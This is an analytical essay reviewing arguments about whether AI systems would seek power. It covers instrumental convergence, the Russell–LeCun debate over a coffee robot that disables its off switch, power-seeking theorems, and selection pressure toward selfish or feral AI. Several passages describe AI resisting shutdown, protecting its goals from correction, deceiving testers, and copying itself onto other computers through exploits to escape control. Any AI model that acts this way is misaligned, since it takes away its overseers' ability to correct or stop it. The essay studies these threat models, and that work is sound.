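Klotz thinks the dispute over motives misses the main danger. He argues that general intelligence is itself hazardous because it lets a species change its surroundings faster than it can predict the results. Even a well-aligned AGI with no wish to dominate anyone would have the same problem.

Klotz draws his evidence from the history of life. Horseshoe crabs have survived for about 450 million years, roughly 1,500 times as long as our species has existed. Animals that survived the extinction of the dinosaurs tended to have small bodies, varied diets and somewhere to shelter, and researchers do not list intelligence among the traits that helped. Mammals with larger brains are also more likely to be endangered, because they have longer pregnancies and fewer young. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop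 nuclear weapons. Klotz concludes that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that threatens the species using it.

Some of these comparisons are unfair. Horseshoe crabs are a group of species, so a fairer comparison than *Homo sapiens* alone would be primates as a group, which are at least 55 million years old. Intelligence is also not the only trait that can wreck an environment. Klotz praises cyanobacteria for lasting billions of years and filling the air with oxygen, but that oxygen was poisonous to much of the life around them and may have helped cause a global ice age.

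Klotz says the most compelling objection to his argument is that an intelligent species could also save itself, for example by deflecting an asteroid. He replies that people have so far created new dangers faster than they have learned to control them, but admits that 300,000 years is too short a record to prove that intelligence is harmful in the long run.

Another difficulty, which he doesn't address, is that the only generally intelligent species we know of also has a strong drive to compete. Rival states built the nuclear arsenals, so the arsenals may be evidence about dominance-seeking primates as much as about intelligence. Zador and LeCun could cite them to support their own view.

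Climate change is a better example for Klotz. The people who burned coal and oil mostly wanted heat, light and transport, and for a long time few of them knew that the emissions would change the climate. An AI system whose only goal was to please its users could similarly cause harm if it acted on a large scale before anyone understood the consequences.

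## Why a system with almost any goal might seek power

Nick Bostrom agrees with Steven Pinker that being smart is different from wanting something. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning one the agent pursues for its own sake. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives the examples of a superintelligence that wants to make paperclips, dance the Macarena or reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. The thesis is only about which minds are possible, not which are likely. A system trained to translate would presumably be more likely to want to translate than to dance.

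Bostrom still expects trouble, because the same means can serve very different goals. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described several of these means as "basic AI drives". An agent can't pursue its goal once it stops running, so it has a reason to keep running. If someone changes its goal, it will stop working towards the old one, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Greater intelligence and more resources would help with most goals. Bostrom later named the general idea instrumental convergence.

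These drives are conclusions that a good planner would reach from nearly any goal, rather than urges, so the argument does not depend on evolution, hormones or a love of power. Stuart Russell's example is a machine told to fetch the coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead".

### Russell, LeCun and the coffee robot

In 2019 Yann LeCun posted a link to *Don't Fear the Terminator*, his article with Anthony Zador, and a public argument followed. The text of the argument is available as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

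Russell described a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the person has a 1% chance of switching the robot off. Leaving the person alone is then worth 0.99 on average and pressing the button is worth 1, so the best plan is to press it, even though nobody gave the robot hatred or a survival instinct.

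LeCun answered that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective. Cars without brakes could kill people, but manufacturers include brakes. In the toy problem, any penalty above 0.01 for pressing the button would make the robot leave the person alone. But that penalty covers only the button, so the robot could still lock the door or hide its off switch. Another participant, Richard Mallah, objected that designers would need too many such caveats to write them all down.

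LeCun replied that designers can add new terms to the objective when problems appear, and pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought the example proved his own point, because a capable company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. Both were right about Facebook, which chose a bad objective and then replaced it. The software did nothing to prevent the replacement, but instrumental convergence is a reason to doubt that a more capable system would be as easy to correct.

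Zador argued that attacking people is risky because others will retaliate. If pressing the button gives the robot a 5% chance of being destroyed before it delivers the coffee, pressing is worth only 0.95, and the robot should leave the person alone. But if the robot is clever enough to cut that risk to 0.1%, pressing is worth 0.999 and becomes the best plan again. Retaliation therefore deters strong machines less than weak ones. Zador added that an all-powerful robot could put a forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that we are also trying to avoid building a machine that nobody can switch off.

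LeCun's best point was that the robot no longer has a reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. How much power is worth seeking depends on how long the goal lasts. Suppose a machine has T days to calculate digits of π and could spend the first day doubling its computing power. If it starts calculating at once, it gets T days' worth of digits. If it doubles its power first, it gets 2(T − 1) days' worth, which is more whenever T is above two. Gallow gives the opposite example of a machine that has to deliver milk as soon as possible, so gathering resources would only delay it. Companies want machines for both short and long tasks, but much of the money is in long projects.

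Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the discussion, suspected that the two sides also disagreed about how much risk was acceptable. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of getting the machine's values right, while Russell would not accept the remaining 0.1% chance of failure if humanity's survival depended on it.

### Whether drives need machinery

Edward Clint objects that complicated mental machinery doesn't appear by accident, which might seem to apply to Omohundro's drives too. In the debate, LeCun made the related claim that instrumental goals are much weaker than hardwired ones. His evidence was the orangutan, which is a weak example for reasons unrelated to AI.

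The reply is that general planning can produce the same behavior as a dedicated drive. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero started with only the rules and a reward for winning. It learned to protect its queen because players who lose their queens tend to lose the game. It protects the queen strongly, but will sacrifice it if that wins the game.

The complaint still applies to many systems. A thermostat has a goal in the sense of steering towards a temperature, but it does nothing to stop anyone from unplugging it. To resist shutdown for instrumental reasons, a system must be able to predict that shutdown would frustrate its goal, find an action that prevents it, and choose actions on that basis. Gallow also asks why an intelligent system needs desires at all. Most technology that performs tasks for us has desires only metaphorically, and he sees no obvious reason why a superintelligence couldn't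 play chess or direct air traffic without wanting anything. A system might solve hard problems when asked and have no lasting goal between requests. Experiments are needed to find out whether today's systems plan to prevent shutdown in the way described above.

### The theorem about optimal policies

"Almost any goal" is a claim about proportions, and Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They represent the world as a finite set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number and stands for the agent's goal. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible.

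Suppose an agent has two choices. One leads to permanent shutdown, and the other keeps it running and lets it choose later among three other end states. The agent cares only about which end state it reaches. If we draw the values of the four end states independently from one continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so staying on is the best choice three times in four.

Turner and colleagues' argument works without the random draw. There are 24 ways to assign any four different values, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, to the four end states. Shutdown gets the highest value in six of them and another state gets it in the other 18, so staying on is best in three-quarters of the assignments.

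The theorem extends this reasoning to much larger worlds, including ones where the agent ends up in a repeating pattern of states. It applies to agents that maximise their long-run average reward. Suppose the outcomes available after one choice include a copy of all those available after another. Then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the first choice as favour the second, provided that the two sets of outcomes don't overlap with each other or with the remaining outcomes in certain ways.

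Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the reward an agent can get starting there, averaged over many goals. If each state's value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across goals, shutdown is worth 1/2 on average, while the best of three other states is worth 3/4 on average. Staying on therefore gives the agent more power, and it is also best for most goals.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" illustrates its result with Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single final state, while a living player can still reach thousands of outcomes. For most reward functions that could replace the usual score, it is therefore best to avoid the ghost.

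Power in this sense means having options, which is far less than ruling over anyone. Seeking it isn't always the best policy. Turner and colleagues built an example in which one action leads to more power than another (3/4 versus 2/3) but is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn goals.

### From optimal policies to trained systems

The theorem rests on assumptions that trained systems often break.

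| Assumption in the theorem | Trained systems |
|---|---|
| The agent follows an optimal policy | Training rarely finds one |
| Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally | Developers choose what to reward |
| The agent knows its state, and its options are fixed | It sees part of the world, and people react to what it does |
| Shutdown is permanent | Owners can restart a model |
| The agent cares about the long run | Many systems do one short task |

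Real agents are not optimal, but this matters less than some of the other differences. An ordinary chess player is far from optimal and still tries not to lose the queen. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold for imperfect agents too, and later theorems do not require optimality.

Treating all goals equally is a bigger problem. Three-quarters of the numbers from 1 to 100 are not prime, but that doesn't help in guessing whether a number is prime if someone chose it for being prime. Likewise, if developers successfully train a system to prefer shutdown whenever they ask for it, the three-in-four figure doesn't apply to that system. In an online discussion of the later theorems, one commenter argued similarly that they show what happens when someone selects from a whole collection of possible agents, which is weaker than showing that a particular agent will probably seek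 power. Jannes Elstner agreed about Turner's own work, but thought that Victoria Krakovna's extension of it pointed more directly towards particular agents seeking power.

Developers have less control than this suggests, though. They choose the rewards used in training, but those rewards need not become the system's own goal, so choosing a good reward does not guarantee a good goal. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes the function that training rewards from any function that the trained system itself tries to maximise. He uses the distinction to argue that simple models of reward leave out too much of an advanced system's thinking.

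Turner and colleagues write that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power, and that they don't yet understand when power-seeking policies would take power away from others. An agent can often keep its options open without reducing anyone else's. The theorem is good evidence that resistance to shutdown can arise without human motives, but it doesn't establish how likely a system trained by a real company is to resist, let alone try to take over.

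### Gallow's random superintelligence

Gallow disputes the inference that an agent will seek power because power would be useful to it. Being a billionaire would help him achieve many of his goals, but he has no plans to become one, because trying would take too much time and would probably fail. An agent should seek power only if the expected benefit outweighs what it must give up to get it.

To test Bostrom's thesis, he imagines a superintelligence whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He proves that if it makes a single choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either one, because every set of desires that favours gaining resources has a mirror image that favours the alternative. This is compatible with the three-in-four result because, in that case, the agent that stays on gets to choose again among three outcomes.

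Gallow finds three biases. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. The expected value of an act with an uncertain result is an average over many outcomes, so it is less likely to be extremely high or extremely low. When there are at least three options, this makes the act less likely to be the best one.

The second is towards keeping its present desires. Suppose the system can either keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. If it keeps its desires, it gets whichever of two outcomes it now values more. If it changes them, it gets a third outcome, in which it chooses *a* with the new desires. If the values it now assigns to these three outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best two times in three.

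The third bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Gallow shows that this is different from a bias towards survival. In a game with up to ten rounds, a system can stop safely at any round or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, go on to the next. There are 11 plans, because it can stop in any of the ten rounds or never stop. Only stopping in the first round avoids roulette altogether, so a system equally likely to adopt any plan would have a 10 in 11 chance of playing roulette in the first round.

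He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". A person who is asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either.

Gallow's argument refutes the claim that catastrophe follows from intelligence plus a random goal. It is less reassuring about the systems companies want to build, because those systems' goals won't be random. A system trained to increase a company's profits for years has far more use for money and computing power than one with a random desire about how the universe is arranged. Developers' choices could also make goals safer than random ones. Gallow accepts that we need more evidence about what future systems will desire.

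The bias he confirms most clearly is towards keeping present desires. He admits that a system with this bias may be unlikely to let people shut it down to change its desires, which would make a faulty system harder to correct.

Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even this bias in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that a rational agent has no obligation to preserve its goals. Someone who stops wanting to climb a mountain hasn't failed to take the necessary means to any goal she still has. They may be right about rationality, but a system could protect its goals without being obliged to. A reader replying to the paper on the forum LessWrong argues that we will probably build systems that judge the future by their present values, because people roughly do that and nobody has a good plan for making very useful systems that don't.

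### Thorstad's bank robbery

David Thorstad, who also doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion, thinks the usual argument conflates three claims. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates them roughly as follows.

1. Power would help many agents to achieve their goals.
2. Many agents would probably pursue power.
3. Many agents would probably pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

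Evidence for the first claim is easy to find, but only the third leads to catastrophe. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

The argument therefore has to establish more than misalignment, since a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. It must show that a system would give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it would accept human disempowerment to get it.

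Researchers have seen many small failures. One program, rewarded when few tomatoes looked dry, put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see them. Another learned to open chests with keys, but then kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were simple systems, and that a model trained on most of human knowledge is much less likely to make such mistakes. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

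That conversation is weak evidence about what a more powerful system would do. A con artist can explain why fraud is wrong, and often understands his victims' values well. Thorstad himself distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation, and the conversation is better evidence of understanding. It does count against the crudest version of the worry, in which a superintelligence takes an instruction literally because it doesn't understand what people meant.

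Thorstad makes a related complaint about an earlier theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. Their model divides the universe into regions and gives a superintelligence resources to distribute among them. If it is indifferent to what happens in one region, it will drain that region whenever the resources are more useful elsewhere, endangering anyone who lives there. But the model doesn't establish that a superintelligence would be indifferent to those people, and he thinks such a moral deficiency needs a separate argument.

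Thorstad is right that nobody has proved it, but his third claim is stronger than the argument for an existential threat requires. In the version Thorstad quotes, Joseph Carlsmith claims only that "some" misaligned systems will seek power over people on a large scale. If 100 systems each had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 63%. Real systems share methods and training data, so their failures wouldn't be independent, and other systems might stop the one that tried. But an argument that AI is safe has to cover the most dangerous system that could succeed, even if most systems are harmless.

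### If the motives are human-like

Thorstad's examples are about people, and most people don't want to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states. A state may want more power without wanting to destroy every rival, because it may also give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

Human goals are also easier to satisfy than the goals in many AI stories. Suppose someone values an ordinary comfortable life at 1, ruling the world at 1.1 and a failed coup at 0. For them, a coup is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 91%. For a machine that values every unit of computing power equally and controls a millionth of the world's supply, it is worth risking everything it has to get the rest if the chance of success is above one in a million. A machine with limited, competing goals would be much safer than this one, even if those goals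 were not quite what its makers intended.

Some people do seek total control, and a few have conquered large parts of a continent. Most others have never had a realistic chance at it, so we don't know how many would refuse. People's ambitions also vary, which protects us somewhat, and copies of a single machine would lack that variation. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would seize absolute power if they could. Among a million different people, about 100 would try, and the rest could resist them. If developers instead picked one mind at random from the same population and copied it a million times, there would be a 1 in 10,000 chance that all the copies would try to seize power, and otherwise none would.

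Human ambition could also cause a catastrophe without changing the machine's own goals. Bengio told the others in 2019 that he worried about someone unleashing dangerous AI out of greed for power, and that this wouldn't require superintelligence. A system could be perfectly aligned with such a person and help them take control from everyone else.

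## Whether natural selection would make AI systems selfish

A system can behave selfishly without making plans and without an ambitious owner. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests and leave the hosts to raise the chicks. This behavior evolved without any planning, because cuckoos that did it left more offspring. Some researchers expect natural selection to act on AI systems too. If they are right, AI systems could evolve selfish behavior even though they lack our evolutionary history.

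### The case that selection favours selfish systems

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that together are enough for natural selection.

1. **Variation.** The individuals in a population differ from one another.
2. **Heredity.** Later individuals resemble the earlier ones they come from.
3. **Differential fitness.** Some variants leave more successors than others.

The conditions for natural selection don't require genes or living things. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI development meets all three. Companies build many different systems, and their customers adapt them further. Developers make new models by modifying old ones, or at least by reusing their data and designs. Successful systems then spread while others disappear. Web browsers went through something similar. Internet Explorer lost its users to Chrome, and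 Microsoft built a later browser on Chrome's underlying technology.

Hendrycks then argues that useful systems would spread, though merely seeming useful may work almost as well. A system that is hard to switch off also has an advantage, because a firm with two equally good systems will probably scrap the one that its daily operations don't depend on. Willingness to break rules helps too. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and a rival tells its agent not to get caught, the rival's agent has the same options and a few more. It will therefore sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy it. These traits could spread quickly, because software can go through many generations in the time people take to raise one.

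Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. A lion that kills a rival's cubs, for example, can mate with their mother sooner, and it doesn't have to know why this works. Hendrycks counts an AI system as selfish if it takes over a task and leaves people jobless, even if it has no idea what a person is. This definition is so broad that it would also cover the power loom.

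Such a broad definition makes Hendrycks's conclusion easier to establish but less alarming. His argument supports a gradual loss of human power better than it supports a hostile takeover. He seems to accept this, since he contrasts his view with the story of a fanatical machine that destroys us, and thinks a paperclip maximiser would lose out to rivals that lack its obsession.

### Why cooperation might leave people out

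Natural selection has also produced much cooperation. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for members of their group that failed to feed, and worker ants spend their lives raising a queen's offspring. Hendrycks reviews the usual explanations for such cooperation and concludes that none of them gives AI systems much reason to help people.

One explanation is kinship. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative when

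relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper

Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so natural selection favours giving up one offspring if a sibling gains more than two as a result. (Hendrycks prints the inequality the wrong way round, but this doesn't affect his argument.) An AI system's relatedness to a person is practically zero, so no benefit to us would be large enough for selection to favour a sacrifice by the AI system. Two copies of the same model have a relatedness close to one, so selection would favour copies that help each other. Hendrycks points out that we are far more closely related to cows than to any AI system, and we would not want AI systems to treat us as we treat cows.

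Reciprocity can support cooperation between strangers, but only if each has something to offer. Hendrycks says people rarely cooperate with ravens, for example. People now supply AI systems with electricity, chips and customers, so we have plenty to offer. He expects this to change once the systems are far more capable than us.

Competition between groups can also reward cooperation within each group. But if people contribute little, a group of only AI systems will do better than one that includes people. Such competition also tends to make groups more hostile to outsiders, as it does in chimpanzees.

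Finally, intelligent systems might reason their way to morality. Hendrycks thinks that relying on this means assuming that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for people, and that the systems will act on them. A system that concluded it should maximise pleasure might replace people with beings that use less space and feel more pleasure.

All of this assumes that AI systems compete for their own reproductive success. Dogs, like AI systems, are not closely related to us, but most are friendly because people chose which ones would breed.

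### Domestication and the two meanings of selection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, as dog breeding also does. To distinguish among populations that meet these conditions, they use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, in which each evolving population has a position along several dimensions. Textbook natural selection occupies only one region of this space. The table compares that region with AI development as they describe it.

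| Dimension | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and recombination | Largely deliberate changes by engineers |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large, including complete redesigns |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many systems, including rivals' |
| Who selects | Nobody | Developers, customers and regulators |

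These differences affect what selection can achieve. The Price equation, a general formula for evolution, divides the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

change in average = (covariance of fitness and trait ÷ average fitness) + average change from parent to offspring

The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. Suppose that half the models in a population score 0 for selfishness and leave one successor each, while the other half score 10 and leave an average of 1.2. Selection then raises the average score from 5 to about 5.45. But if engineers retrain every successor of a selfish model to score 9 instead of 10, the average falls to about 4.91. We can use Lewontin's conditions to establish that selection is acting on a trait, but not to determine whether deliberate design has a larger effect in the opposite direction.

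Boudry and Friederich think the most important dimension is who does the selecting. They use a common biological test, under which a population is domesticated if people control which individuals reproduce. Animals that escape this control go feral. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most of them choose their own mates. Today's AI systems are much more thoroughly domesticated. GPT-5, for example, exists because OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 competed and reproduced in the wild.

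Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks shifts between two meanings of natural selection. He uses the broad meaning, which includes breeding, to show that selection acts on AI. But his evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from lions and cuckoos, which nobody bred. His conclusion follows only if both steps use the same meaning. Selection in the broad sense has made many dogs less aggressive over generations, because people killed the ones that bit or refused to breed from them.

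Hendrycks anticipated this objection in an appendix. He argues that competition often dictates what people select. A company that would prefer a safer model may have to choose the most profitable one, so he sees little use in distinguishing natural from artificial selection. Boudry and Friederich reply with their examples of aviation and nuclear power, where competition rewarded safety.

The charge of shifting meanings seems correct. Lewontin's conditions alone give no reason to expect selfish AI, and neither does competition among breeders. But the strength of an answer that relies on breeders depends on their aims and on how well they can see what they are breeding.

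### Where domestication fails

Boudry and Friederich concede that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. If an army selected the systems that were best at killing, they would still be domesticated, because people would control their reproduction. Some fighting dogs are domesticated too, yet are a danger even to their owners. Someone could also set up a truly Darwinian contest on purpose. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagines a walled park in which millions of robots fight for control of a factory, and the winners get to build more of themselves. Boudry and Friederich agree that such a contest would probably produce machines that seek dominance and resist being switched off.

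Boudry and Friederich also consider the argument that a system that understands how people select it could use deception to hide any trait they would reject. They agree that a selfish system would do this, but object that the argument is circular, because it assumes the selfishness that evolution was supposed to explain. For natural selection to be responsible, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the designers noticing and correcting it. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this. Their objection bears more on whether natural selection would make AI selfish than on whether AI is dangerous. Deception could still protect selfishness that came from another source, and they admit that victims would find little consolation in knowing that natural selection had not caused it.

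Boudry and Friederich's largest concession is that blind selection could take over if AI systems went feral, meaning that they copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for money and computing time. They think this would be dangerous for all the reasons Hendrycks gives. They add that a superintelligence might instead plan its own evolution, because it would have no reason to leave its future to chance.

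A reader commenting on one of Boudry's essays pointed out that feral dogs keep many of the traits people gave them, such as wagging their tails and being more likely to lick a person than to bite. An escaped AI system would similarly start with any docility its makers had trained into it. That docility would protect people for a while, but how long would depend on how quickly the system's descendants went through generations. Dingoes descend from dogs that people brought to Australia thousands of years ago, and they now live as wild predators. Software could go through as many generations in far less time.

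### The exchange over evolvable AI

The dispute reached the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, which warns about AI systems whose components, learning rules or conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, wrote it with Luc Steels, who founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Eörs Szathmáry, who is known for his work on major evolutionary transitions, such as the origin of multicellular life. They think evolvable AI could be the next such transition.

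Müller and his co-authors distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. This is almost the same as Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domestication and ferality. But Müller's group thinks current research is moving towards the ecosystem, and that evolvable AI could become dangerous long before it matches human intelligence. Viruses are a good reason to take this seriously, since they kill millions of people and have no intelligence.

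AI could also evolve faster than any animal. A blacksmith's children don't inherit his muscles, but an AI system could pass on what it has learned and improve its successors by design instead of relying on random mutations. Steels calls the potential speed "deeply alarming" in a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria picking up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria. A language model could likewise work out what it needs to survive, find code that provides it and add that code to itself.

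Some of the evidence that software can evolve selfishness comes from Tierra, a virtual world that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Short programs in Tierra copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Ray's first organism had 80 instructions. Parasites with 45 soon appeared. They had lost the instructions for copying and used their neighbours' instead. Other programs then evolved ways to exploit the parasites. Nobody had designed the parasites or the programs that exploited them. None of the programs was intelligent, and none could leave Tierra, because they ran only on its simulated computer.

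A newer example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of AI agents that write code. It picks an agent, uses a language model to produce a modified version, and tests the result. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry says that Müller and his co-authors see such methods as moving towards an ecosystem. He objects that the agents reproduce according to their scores on coding tests that people chose. He is right that this is still breeding, however open-ended the results are.

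The two sides also disagree about whether people can keep control of what they breed. Müller and his co-authors argue that farmers selected for traits such as milk and sugar production, which don't affect who is in charge, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which closes "the very gap that enables human control". Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. That is true, but a chess program can only choose moves on a board. A general agent with access to a company's computers has many more ways to escape control, even if escaping is not its goal.

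Control of copying is also less centralised than the word "breeder" suggests. Some developers release their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with suitable hardware can then copy and modify the model. Müller and his co-authors think this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry points out that thousands of uncoordinated people bred the old varieties of crops and dogs, and that breeders with different tastes are unlikely to converge on one selfish type. This is a good argument about the average system, but a single breeder who selects for breaking into computers could still do a lot of damage. Boudry would blame the breeder for this rather than blind evolution, but the harm to the victims would be the same.

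In July PNAS published a short letter from Boudry, "Domesticated, not feral", together with an answer. In that answer, *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even breeding can go wrong, because people can judge complex systems only by their behaviour and will miss rare failures. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses, 10,000 tests do indeed have a 99% chance of missing the failure. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. But a rare flaw that a dog breeder overlooked affected only one dog, whereas a developer may run millions of copies of a flawed model.

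Müller and his co-authors also invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry thinks the principle has a poor record. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to more deaths from air pollution. But he accepts that irreversible catastrophes may deserve special treatment, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

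Both sides therefore want to prevent such agents from operating outside human control, and they disagree mainly about how close the danger is. Müller and his co-authors go further, calling for "absolute and complete" central human control of AI reproduction. This seems hard to reconcile with the free release of model weights.

### How much screening is enough

A simple calculation shows what breeders need to do. Suppose that a variant able to copy itself makes up 1% of a population of AI systems and multiplies 10% faster per cycle than the rest. The ratio of the variant to the others starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each cycle. The variant reaches half the population when

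1.1^t = 99

which gives t = ln 99 ÷ ln 1.1, or about 48 cycles. After another 48 it makes up about 99%.

The danger depends heavily on how long a cycle lasts. Forty-eight cycles take 24 years if a company needs six months to produce each new generation of models, but about seven weeks if the systems copy themselves once a day.

If people find and delete a fraction *s* of the variant each cycle and leave the others alone, the ratio of the variant to the others changes by a factor of 1.1 × (1 − *s*). This is below 1 when *s* is greater than 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9%. Deleting 20% each cycle shrinks the variant from 1% of the population to under 0.3% in ten cycles. Deleting 5% only slows its growth, so it reaches half the population in about 104 cycles instead of 48.

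This is encouraging because screening can defeat the variant even if it misses most copies. But the screening has to distinguish the variant from other systems, since deleting 20% of all systems would leave the ratio of the variant to the others growing as fast as before.

The variant can also change. Suppose one in a hundred of its copies is harder to recognise, so people delete only 5% of these each cycle, compared with 20% of the others. The easily recognised copies shrink by 12% per cycle, while the harder-to-recognise ones grow by 4.5%. The harder-to-recognise copies begin as one in 10,000 of the whole population and reach half of it in about 209 cycles. Antibiotic resistance spreads in much the same way. In their April paper, Müller and his co-authors warn that any imperfect attempt to contain an evolving AI will select for the ability to get around it.

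Boudry agrees, and thinks it would probably be very hard to wipe out feral AI completely. But he expects a long arms race, with obedient AI systems hunting down the feral ones. Computer viruses have been in a similar race with antivirus software for decades without causing a global catastrophe. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

The comparison with parasites works best when the parasite depends on its host. But the chytrid fungus can infect many kinds of amphibian, so it can survive the loss of any one of them, and it has helped to wipe out dozens of species. Feral AI might also resemble a competitor more than a parasite. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, AI systems and people already use the same energy and computing power, and an efficient self-copying system could divert resources that we need.

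### Whether AI systems can copy themselves

There is some evidence that AI systems can already copy themselves. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Pan and others as showing that AI systems have done so without being explicitly told to. They also cite a 2026 paper by Air and others as showing that models can exploit weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorised copies of themselves. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but they think it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

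Making one copy is much easier than sustaining a population. To sustain a population, each copy must produce, on average, at least one more that survives long enough to do the same. Suppose every copy attacks ten computers, succeeds with 15% of them, and loses half of its new copies before they can spread further. Each copy then leaves 0.75 successors, and the population dies out. If the success rate doubles to 30%, each leaves 1.5, and the population grows by half in every generation. A moderate improvement in hacking could therefore determine whether the copies die out or spread widely.

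Large models are also awkward to copy. Moving a model with one terabyte of weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. Holding it in memory takes 13 H100 chips, which would cost about $390,000 at $30,000 each. Few computers are that powerful, and their owners would probably notice if someone else was using them. An ordinary computer virus, by contrast, can run on almost any laptop. Smaller AI models would spread more easily but are less capable.

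Perfect copies don't evolve either. Most computer viruses spread without varying, and digital copying makes very few errors. AI systems would have to alter themselves or each other, and pass the alterations on. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a further letter to PNAS, propose testing for five properties:

- the system can create new copies or instances of itself;
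- its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions;
- something produces variation, such as fine-tuning or rewriting its own code;
- rewards, market success or the need to evade detection favour some variants;
- it has access to the outside world, for example through a browser or cloud computing.

The list adds independent copying and outside access to Lewontin's conditions. Some agents already have several of these properties. Rana and Singh cite one that rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory while running. They want developers to record each system's ancestry and to prevent agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. These rules would also make the dispute in PNAS easier to settle, because people could check how many of the five properties a system has instead of arguing whether it is nearly feral.

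*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* sets a much stricter condition, arguing that computers will not evolve into humans' successors unless they can replicate completely without human help and keep getting better at it. This may be true of a permanent takeover, but a lineage can spread and evolve well before it can replicate without help. Biological viruses can't reproduce without their hosts' cells, and computer viruses run on machines that people build.

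### Selection for fooling the evaluators

In his reply to Müller and his co-authors, Boudry writes that a deployed language model's future spread does not depend on how well it deceives anyone. This is doubtful, because developers test a model before they release it and often build later models from the ones that did well, so a model that deceives its testers is more likely to have successors.

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) models a world in which AI systems design their own successors, but people decide how much computing power each system's successors receive. People therefore control reproduction, which makes the systems domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense.

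Harris represents all possible programs as an infinite branching tree. Each program has fixed probabilities of designing particular successors, and its fitness is the amount of computing power that people give them. A lineage's size is multiplied by its average fitness in each generation, so its long-run success depends on the geometric mean of those averages. For example, a lineage whose average fitness alternates between 3 and 1 grows 243-fold in ten generations, while one whose average fitness is always 1.8 grows 357-fold, even though the first has the higher ordinary average, at 2.

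Fitness does not have to rise in this model, because a program could design a successor that is completely different and much worse, whereas biological mutations are mostly small. To guarantee improvement, Harris assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, whose descendants stay like it. A good design can then persist while other programs produce new ones, and the population concentrates at the highest fitness it can reach.

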